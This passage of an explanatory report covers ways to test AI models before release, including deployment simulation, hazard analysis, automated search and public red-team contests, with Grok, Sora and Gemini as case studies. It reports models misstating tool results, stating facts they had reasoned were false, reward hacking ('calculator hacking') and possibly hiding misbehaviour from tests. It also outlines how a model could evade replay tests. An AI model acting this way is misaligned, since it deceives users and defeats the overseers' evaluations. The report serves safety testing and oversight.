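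Overall, the simulation was no better than guessing that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, by a margin that could easily be chance. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, though, because a guess of no change is bound to be wrong when the rate has changed, and nobody knows beforehand which categories will change.

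The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
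| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. A developer who assumed no change would have missed the increase.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning credit in training through behaviour the trainers didn't intend. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it more than tripled.

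Error = 35.2 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 21 times too low.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the model's real rates, so any gap had to come from differences between the simulation and the product. Those differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly blame a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software in ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed.

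Typical errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts for the GPT-5 series. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 per 100,000.

The announcement also describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but only the first set was made entirely before the model's release. The researchers registered that set on 6 March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they had looked at the results. The March forecasts didn't beat either of the simpler methods by a statistically significant margin.

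### What the audit can find

Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding something new. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have revealed it before that model's release. However, they ran the audit after the release, and calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. One fairly common behaviour isn't enough to show how many others the audit would catch.

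The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. If so, any kind it missed probably occurs in no more than about one in 35,000 replies.

The method will usually miss rare failures. OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurred at that rate would appear about 5,000 times in every billion images, and OpenAI's users make billions of images each week.

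The comparison after release doesn't check the graders either, because the same graders label both the simulated and the real replies. If a grader misses half of the hateful replies in each set, the forecast could match the measured rate perfectly, but both would be half the true rate.

Of the four kinds of missed failure, untested failures are the ones deployment simulation finds best, because real users supply situations that a test writer left out. It can also find some unimagined failures through the audit, but it can't correct a bad scoring rule or stop a company from accepting a known problem. If the company publishes its forecasts before launch, though, it can't easily claim later that it didn't know.

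Outsiders can't easily run the same test because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally have no access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Using WildChat, the test also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons, a modest improvement over chance. Anyone can use WildChat to compare models from different companies.

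### Can a model recognise a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* treats this as a threat to any conclusion drawn from tests. One remedy it lists is to make tests resemble real use, which replayed conversations do almost by definition.

To see whether this works, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

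A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests of whether the model would scheme or cheat. The rate in simulated conversations was again much closer to the rate in real use.

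Later results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work.

Coding tasks are harder to replay because the model keeps using tools, and OpenAI couldn't run an unreleased model on live systems. Instead, OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When a judge had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where guessing at random would give 50%.

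OpenAI still found the replay useful for comparing the two models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and Sol 73. The gap was similar after excluding every task where either model had mentioned being tested, so awareness of the test probably doesn't explain Astra's better result. But this check would miss any awareness that a model didn't write down.

The essay *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* argues that a model with bad aims wouldn't need to recognise tests, because it could behave well by default and misbehave only when confident that its actions were real. Replay partly answers this objection because it includes many of the clues found in real use. But a model that waited for a clue missing from the replay, such as a response from a live system, would still pass.

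We can explain all the main image and video failures without assuming that the models recognized they were being tested. Gemini drew its racially mixed groups of German soldiers for anyone who asked, and Grok posted its edits in public. Test recognition is more plausible in the language models that work with an image generator, such as the one that reasons before an image is drawn in ChatGPT's thinking mode, but nobody seems to have measured it there.

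### Pictures, video and functions without a past

Williams and colleagues excluded every conversation with a file attachment because their software couldn't process them. Their accuracy figures therefore don't cover photo editing, where a user uploads a photo and asks for a change.

OpenAI's later system cards suggest that it still tests images the older way, with sets of prompts chosen in advance. For Astra, OpenAI used deployment simulation on coding tasks but tested image inputs with a set of forbidden requests. That same month, it evaluated Images 2.5 on its fixed set of adversarial prompts and did not report replaying past requests.

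A version for images should be possible, since OpenAI has billions of past requests, but it would raise problems that text doesn't. A company can remove names from a conversation, but removing a person's identity from a portrait would change the picture it wants to test. Users also edit images in rounds, so a replay of the third edit would have the new model edit a picture that the old model had produced. In preliminary experiments with text, Williams and colleagues gained little by simulating more than one reply, but that may not hold for images, where each edit starts from the previous picture.

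A new function has no past traffic to replay, which is the biggest limit of this method. The table gives a rough judgement of what each company could have replayed before its failure.

| Product | Past inputs | What a replay might have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's pictures of people | Text conversations with Bard, which had no image generator before February 2024 | Very little |
| The Sora 2 app | Requests to the first Sora | Which famous people users asked for, but not what they would share in a public feed |
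| Grok's photo edits | Public replies on X from May 2025 onwards | How often users asked Grok to undress women, and how often it complied |
| Just Eat's menu pictures | The menus themselves | Nearly all the errors, if the graders recognised them |

Just Eat had ideal material for a replay, because restaurants had already written the text its software would receive. For Grok, a replay would have measured a problem that people at xAI had already seen.

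Smaller products can use the same method. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a company that ran the old and new versions of its conversational assistant on the same replayed traffic. The company compared how often each version created five kinds of risk, such as making a false promise or mishandling a refund, and found no statistically reliable increase. One development version had passed the correctness checks but failed a separate risk check, so the company didn't roll it out further. However, the comparison could detect only the five kinds of risk that somebody had listed in advance.

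For a function with no past traffic, evaluators can ask a language model to play the user. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) includes instructions for judging how well such a simulated user reproduces a real one, and warns of simulated users who write more neatly than real people or pack several follow-up questions into one message. Under these instructions, the judge scores how the user behaves and ignores whether the topic is the same. A high score would therefore show that simulated users write like real ones, but not that they would make the same requests. For a new photo-editing button, a developer mainly needs to predict what users will request.

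### Hazard analysis, worked through for a photo-editing button

Hazard analysis starts from a product's design, so it doesn't require user traffic. Both methods that Rismani and colleagues tried on image generators follow a fixed procedure, which a company could apply to a planned feature, such as a new button, before building it.

Suppose a social network plans to let any user edit a photo someone else has posted. The user types a request, and the product posts the edited photo as a public reply.

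In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts list what each part is supposed to do. They then ask whether it could fail completely, work only partly, do too much or do something unintended. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to get its priority. The scores below are invented.

| Part | Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
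|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request check | Allows "put her in a bikini" because the rule covers only nudity | 8 | 9 | 7 | 504 |
| Photo check | Takes a 15-year-old for an adult | 10 | 4 | 8 | 320 |
| Image model | Changes the face of someone else in the photo | 4 | 7 | 3 | 84 |
| Request check | Refuses a shop's picture of its own swimwear | 2 | 6 | 4 | 48 |

The team would work on the bikini request first. The priorities are only a rough guide, because multiplying the scores can rank a rare but severe failure below a common but minor one. For example, a failure with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets a priority of 60, below the 84 for a changed face.

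This list has no row for the public reply. The posting step works as its designers intended, so an analyst who checks each part for breakdowns could easily miss it.

System-theoretic process analysis is more likely to catch this failure because the analysts start with what people could lose. In this case, a woman could lose control over how others see her, and the hazard is that the product publishes a sexualised picture of her without her consent. The analysts then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and ask how each action could do harm.

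| Who or what acts | Action | How it could be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Posts the edited picture | Publishes it under a stranger's photo |
| The safety team | Sets a rule on revealing clothes | Delivers it after the launch |
| The woman in the photo | Blocks edits of her pictures | Can't, because the product has no such setting |
| Managers | Pause the button | Wait until the pictures have spread |

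In the last step, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen. For example, the safety team might act late because it can't see what the button posts, so it doesn't know the old rule is failing. Rismani and colleagues found a similar gap in their model of an image generator, where the product team never saw what the output filter had caught. An analyst drawing this diagram for X would have had trouble connecting its safety staff to xAI, since the staff had reportedly struggled to find the right team to contact.

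Each unsafe action can then become a requirement with a test. One might be that the product must never publish an edit that undresses someone in another user's photo. Testers could check this with two accounts and a few dozen requests.

Hazard analysis can therefore find failures that nobody had imagined, and it gives testers specific cases for failures that nobody had tested. If the analysts treat the grader as part of the system, it can also find failures that were scored wrongly. It won't prevent a failure that managers have already decided to accept, but it will give the company a dated record of who knew about it.

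The method is fairly quick. The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each of six analyses, which together produced more than 50 possible failures. Some seemed to be new to the research literature. For example, a filter meant to remove foreign words from training data might also remove new English words that particular social groups had coined, making the tool less useful to artists from those groups.

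There is much less evidence that hazard analysis works than there is for deployment simulation. Rismani and colleagues compared their lists with published research, but they couldn't check them against failures that hadn't happened yet. The results depend on who does the analysis and what they include in the diagram. For example, an analyst who leaves out the person in the photo will probably not notice that this person has no way to object. The researchers also warn that a company that rewards fast launches may do the analysis badly.

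### Automated search

Software can search for failures that no analyst would have the patience to find. In 2023, some image generators were already failing in ways their developers hadn't tested for. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) built MultiMon, a system for finding such failures before release, and described it in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*.

MultiMon searches for pairs of sentences that mean different things but lead to the same picture, which must be wrong for at least one of them. Generating millions of pictures to find such pairs would take too much computation, so MultiMon compares the sentences using CLIP, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Many image generators of the time used CLIP to process prompts. If CLIP gives two sentences nearly the same numbers, a generator that depends on it will have trouble distinguishing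 them.

The search has three stages:

- **Scraping.** MultiMon compares the sentences in a large collection and keeps pairs that CLIP treats as nearly identical but a second language model treats as different. One such pair is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups".
- **Categorising.** GPT-4 reads 150 of these pairs and describes the patterns behind them, such as a failure to distinguish "few" from "many".
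- **Generating.** GPT-4 writes new pairs that fit each pattern, and MultiMon checks whether CLIP confuses those too.

MultiMon found 14 patterns, including trouble with negation, numbers and the positions of objects. The researchers gave the new pairs to five image generators and checked the pictures by hand. The generators made a mistake on 80% of the pairs, compared with 20.5% of pairs from a simpler method. Without the scraped examples, language models named only two of the 14 patterns, so they couldn't have produced the list from memory.

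The search can find failures that nobody imagined because nobody has to suggest the patterns. But it needs a second model that can distinguish the two texts. In the Just Eat case, that model would have had to distinguish "bacon and egg soda", which is made with soda bread, from "bacon and egg in a glass of soda", as someone in Belfast could. If it had not been trained on text about soda bread, it would have treated the two phrases as the same, and MultiMon would have discarded the pair.

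MultiMon would also have missed Gemini's images of soldiers if a prompt rewriter caused them, because it examines the user's prompt before any rewriting. It can't detect the problems with Grok's edits or Sora's videos of Martin Luther King, because those outputs mostly showed what the user had asked for. And a generator that doesn't use CLIP to encode prompts may not make the same errors as CLIP.

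Later automated searches often start from a known harm. OpenAI uses attacker models, such as GPT-Red, to try to get forbidden help from its language models. Some of these attackers adapt to each answer over several turns. OpenAI counts the defence as successful only if the model avoids unsafe help in every attempt, which is a much stricter standard than an average over fixed prompts. It also takes half the prompts in its fixed sets from an attacker that it didn't use to generate training data, so that a model can't score well just by learning one attacker's patterns.

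These attackers are good at finding untested phrasings, but somebody has to tell them what counts as success, so they are unlikely to report a harm that the rules don't cover. The audit in deployment simulation is closer to MultiMon's original aim, because it looks for a pattern first and names it afterwards. The later work on forecasting rare behaviours estimates how often a known failure will occur.

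### Public contests

People outside a company may notice harms that its staff and automated tests miss. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes a public contest to find prompts that look safe but lead an image generator to produce unsafe pictures. The organisers argue that private red teams are too small and often compensate with automated attacks, which miss subtle harms.

Participants' prompts mentioned red wine, tomato juice, paint, jam and red sauce, all of which can pass for blood in a picture. A filter that searches the text for violent words would not flag "jam". The contest was valuable because many people with different ideas looked for tricks like this, rather than one tester writing a hundred variations of a trick they already knew. The organisers then published the labelled prompts so that other developers could test their own systems.

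A contest can therefore reveal both unimagined and untested failures, especially when it attracts people from places and communities that the developer's staff don't know well. Benchmarks built from public posts draw on the same variety, but they can only cover what users have already shared. Because contestants deliberately try to cause failures, their prompts are a poor guide to how often a failure will occur in ordinary use.

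The judges' rules still affect which failures a contest rewards. If a contest for Sora 2 had judged entries by OpenAI's launch policy, a video of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing groceries would have earned nothing, because the policy allowed it. An open category for "anything that seems wrong" would help, though someone would have to read many complaints about minor flaws such as six-fingered hands. Contestants also need to use the system, so a developer that wants a contest before launch has to give some of the public early access.

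## Should release itself serve as the last test?

Tests before launch will always leave some failures for users to find, so developers also use the release to learn about them. This is reasonable when a menu tool confuses soda bread with cola, but much harder to justify when the failure is a sexualised picture of a stranger who never agreed to take part in a test.

### The case for learning from release

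The argument for using release as the last test has three premises: no test can cover everything people will do with a product, a limited release will reveal what the tests missed, and the developer can then fix the faults before they cause much harm.

OpenAI relied on this argument for Sora 2. Its summary of the system card describes an "iterative approach to safety" that focuses on areas where context is especially important or where the risks are not yet fully understood. OpenAI admitted the first users by invitation, restricted video uploads and uploads of images showing photorealistic people, and set strict thresholds for content involving minors. It said it would keep learning from how people used Sora 2 and refine the system.

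The first premise is hard to dispute. A company would need to test more images than its users will ever make to rule out every rare fault, and it has no past user requests to test a new function with. Some information, such as which jokes users will copy from one another, doesn't exist until the public has the product.

Developers have also learned from their releases. Google added a check of historical groups after the Gemini failure, and OpenAI apparently closed a loophole in Sora that allowed Zelensky lookalikes within days.

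### What a limited release can miss

A company can learn about a fault from a limited release only if the fault occurs and somebody reports it. Suppose 10,000 invited users make 70 images each in the first week, and a fault occurs once in 100,000 images.

Expected failures: 700,000 ÷ 100,000 = 7

If each failure has a one in ten chance of leading to a report, the chance that the company hears nothing is:

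0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

So the fault could appear seven times and still have nearly even odds of going unreported.

Complaints are a poor way to detect some of the worst misuse. Someone who asks a chatbot to undress a colleague in a photo gets what he wanted, so he has no reason to complain, and if he does it privately, she may never find out. Complaints are more likely when the result upsets someone who sees it, such as a café owner whose sandwich is shown in a glass of cola. But they can be slow even for obvious errors, since Just Eat's trial had run for a few months before the company apologised.

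A small release also can't show what happens when large numbers of users start copying each other, as they did on X. A trial of Grok's image edits with a few thousand users might have revealed that people would request bikinis, but not that the requests would become a craze.

Sora's restrictions show how a company can limit the wrong thing. The limits on uploads helped protect people whose faces the model hadn't learned, but users could generate clips of Martin Luther King without uploading a photo. Invitations controlled who could make a clip, but the number of users didn't stay small for long, and anyone could watch a clip once a user had posted it on another site.

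### Harm that a fix can't undo

Google could switch off Gemini's pictures of people and take its time repairing the feature, but switching off Grok's edits did not help a woman whose edited picture other people had already saved. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, says in the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing such content after the harm is done, or being transparent about it, "is not nearly enough".

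Volunteers in an ordinary trial know they are taking a risk and can leave. Bernice King hadn't asked for a video of her father, and most of the women in Grok's pictures hadn't asked Grok for anything. The experiment harmed them, and they got no use from the product.

A smaller release would have reduced that harm without making it acceptable. The estimate by Conger and colleagues works out to about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If X had opened the function to 1% of its users and they had behaved the same way, Grok would still have posted about 2,000 a day. X would have harmed people to learn something users had already demonstrated the previous May.

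OpenAI reserves the iterative approach largely for risks that nobody fully understands, which suggests a sensible limit. Release can be a legitimate test when the developer can't answer the question any other way, the harm is minor or reversible, and it falls mainly on people who chose to use the product. Grok's edits met none of these conditions, and testers could have found the problem beforehand with two accounts and a few requests.

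The Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. are a harder case. OpenAI could easily have found out that the app would make them, but perhaps not how many people would want them or how cruel they would be. It could still have asked some families first.

### Ways to make a release safer

Defenders of learning from release would reply that these are arguments for releasing carefully. In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users or functions and widens access later. Limiting functions is often more useful than limiting the number of users, because it can remove a particular danger entirely. Google launched Gemini Omni Flash without the ability to change what a person in a video says. OpenAI had relaxed some of Sora's limits on photos of real people by March 2026.

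A developer can also leave a risky function off by default. X, for example, could have blocked edits to a photo until the person who posted it allowed them. That would have stopped most of the abuse in replies to women's own photos, though it wouldn't have protected someone whose former partner had posted the picture. Sora's cameo feature used a similar rule for living people. But fewer people will use a function that is off by default, so the company will learn more slowly.

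Monitoring can make up for some of the missing complaints. AI Forensics counted Grok's pictures of people in minimal attire in a sample of public posts. X had every image and could have run the same count daily. It would have helped to decide before launch what share of such pictures would trigger a pause, since managers will be reluctant to stop a feature once it is popular. But monitoring only covers what someone has chosen to count, so a daily tally of nudity and gore in Gemini's pictures would have missed the soldiers.

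To withdraw a faulty function quickly, a company must be able to turn off that function alone. Google did this when it turned off pictures of people without closing the chatbot. X's first restriction was much less precise. It limited image editing to paying users, but Futurism points out that those users could still undress people in images, and that the web version of Grok kept producing graphic images for free.

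### How quickly the companies acted

The table shows the number of days from launch to the restriction that most directly addressed the complaints. The Grok figure uses the launch date implied by Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*, though the edit button may have reached some users a few days earlier.

| | Gemini | Sora 2 | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1 February 2024 | 30 September 2025 | 29 December 2025 |
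| Main restriction | 22 February: no pictures of people | 16 October: no videos of King | 14 January: no edits putting real people in revealing clothes |
| Days between them | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| What prompted it | Users' posts and press coverage | A request from King's estate | Public protest, the press and regulators |

Grok's fault did far more damage than Gemini's, even though Gemini's lasted longest, so the number of days a fault lasts is a poor measure of the response to it. A function that publishes hundreds of thousands of images a day needs a much faster response.

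The comparison also changes if the delay is counted from when the company knew about the problem. Google turned off pictures of people the day after it publicly said it was working on the problem. OpenAI acted nine days after Bernice King's post. X acted 13 days after an xAI employee told a user that the team was looking into it, and about eight months after the first reports of the same misuse in 2025.

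Pressure from regulators probably made X act sooner. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted the company on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and X announced its block two days later. By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had imposed bans over the images. The sequence doesn't prove that regulators caused either change, because X was also facing a global backlash, which Chan (2026) had already described on 6 January in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*.

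In all three cases, the pressure came from outside the company. No public evidence suggests that a company's own monitoring led to any of these restrictions, although such monitoring is supposed to make an early release safe.

### What still failed after the fixes

X's restrictions partly worked. AI Forensics measured a sharp fall by mid-January in pictures on X of people in minimal attire, but reported that Grok's own website and app could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, the group was still finding Grok Imagine material showing suspected minors, which it reported to the French authorities.

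Determined users could also get around the block. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that the safeguards stopped the more obvious requests but not more inventive ones. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) describes a Reuters test in which nine reporters gave Grok dozens of prompts after X announced its new limits. Grok still produced sexualised images, even when the reporters said the people shown hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

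These results are compatible with the fall that AI Forensics measured, because the group looked at what ordinary users posted, while the reporters were trying to make Grok fail. The reporters' test doesn't show how often abuse continued, but it shows that Grok could ignore an explicit statement in the prompt that the person had refused. Filters usually have no information about whether someone consented, but in this test the prompt included it.

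In June 2026, five months after xAI had promised to act, a Wired investigation found that Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes of prominent women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI removed the links the journalists had found. Some of this material may have predated the January restrictions, so the finding is better evidence of poor removal than of new failures in the generator.

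OpenAI's pause was also incomplete, because it covered only King.

### What European law requires before launch

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess some risks before they launch a function. According to the European Commission's announcement of 26 January 2026, X had to prepare a risk assessment of any Grok functions with a "critical impact" on its risk profile and send it to the Commission before deploying them. The Commission has not found that X broke this obligation. It is investigating that question and whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks. X could still dispute whether a particular function had a critical impact.

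A breach would fall under Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the act, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The Commission has set no public deadline, according to CADE's *Commission expands DSA investigation into X to cover Grok integration*, and Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle also found that X's annual risk reports treat the protection of minors mainly as a matter of age checks and access controls. This gives little attention to children who appear in other people's pictures and may not use X at all.

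The Commission has already fined X €120 million for other reasons, namely deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and inadequate data access for researchers, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Fines under the act are rare. By early December 2026, the Commission had reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases and fined three companies, inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports. The Commission says in its defence that its decisions have to survive in court.

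### The British case

UK law also requires platforms to carry out an assessment of illegal content and, since March 2025, to limit users' exposure to it and remove it quickly. Ofcom is investigating, among other things, whether X updated its assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

The case was still open at the last update on 14 October 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator has narrowed the case to illegal content, including how X handles reports and complaints. Ofcom hasn't issued a provisional notice, which would set out a suspected breach and let X respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court can order internet providers to block a site.

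In February, Ofcom announced its own audit of X and Grok, in which researchers would use accounts and devices under Ofcom's control, according to Digital Policy Alert. The audit could show how Grok behaved after the January restrictions, but not what X had checked before launch.

Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app because the Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots. The company, now called SpaceXAI, still agreed to restrictions after talking to the regulator. One was supposed to stop people generating images of real people in revealing clothes, and a later one blocks pornographic images for users in the UK.

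Regulators can also investigate how a platform prepared for a launch. On 6 October, Ofcom opened a case into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before releasing it.

### A ban, and a standard with test criteria

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has gone beyond requiring an assessment and banned systems designed to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also keeps other systems that can create such material off the market unless they have adequate technical safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that these safeguards include safe prompt design and abuse detection. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

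The ban may also cover general-purpose image generators. 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) quotes the law firm Taylor Wessing, which thinks the ban can apply if users can predictably obtain such images without substantial technical changes and the product lacks proper protection. If so, companies would have good reason to take earlier misuse seriously, because reports like those of May 2025 make the next failure predictable.

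The ban may not apply to everything Grok did. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* describes it as covering an identifiable person's "intimate" parts and sexually explicit activities. A bikini picture might fall outside that definition, depending largely on how regulators interpret it. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

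Enforcement will also be difficult. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest "nudifier" sites were still online on the first day of the ban, and that outsiders couldn't verify their safeguards.

In October 2026, the European standards body ETSI published a specification on deepfakes, TS 104 275, that could help developers show that their safeguards exist. Biometric Update's *ETSI releases specification to help mitigate AI deepfake risk* describes its requirements for a system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The requirements include risk assessments, documentation, human oversight, content filtering, labelling and continued monitoring for misuse. The specification also provides test scenarios with pass/fail criteria, so that an organisation can check whether the right protections are in place.

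A specification of this kind gives regulators and customers something definite to ask about, even though it is not a law. A developer can easily answer yes to "Did you test for misuse?" but will find it harder to explain away a failed scenario. The value of a pass still depends on the scenario. Grok could have passed one in which a user uploads a photo and asks for nudity, yet failed one in which a stranger asks for a bikini in a public reply.
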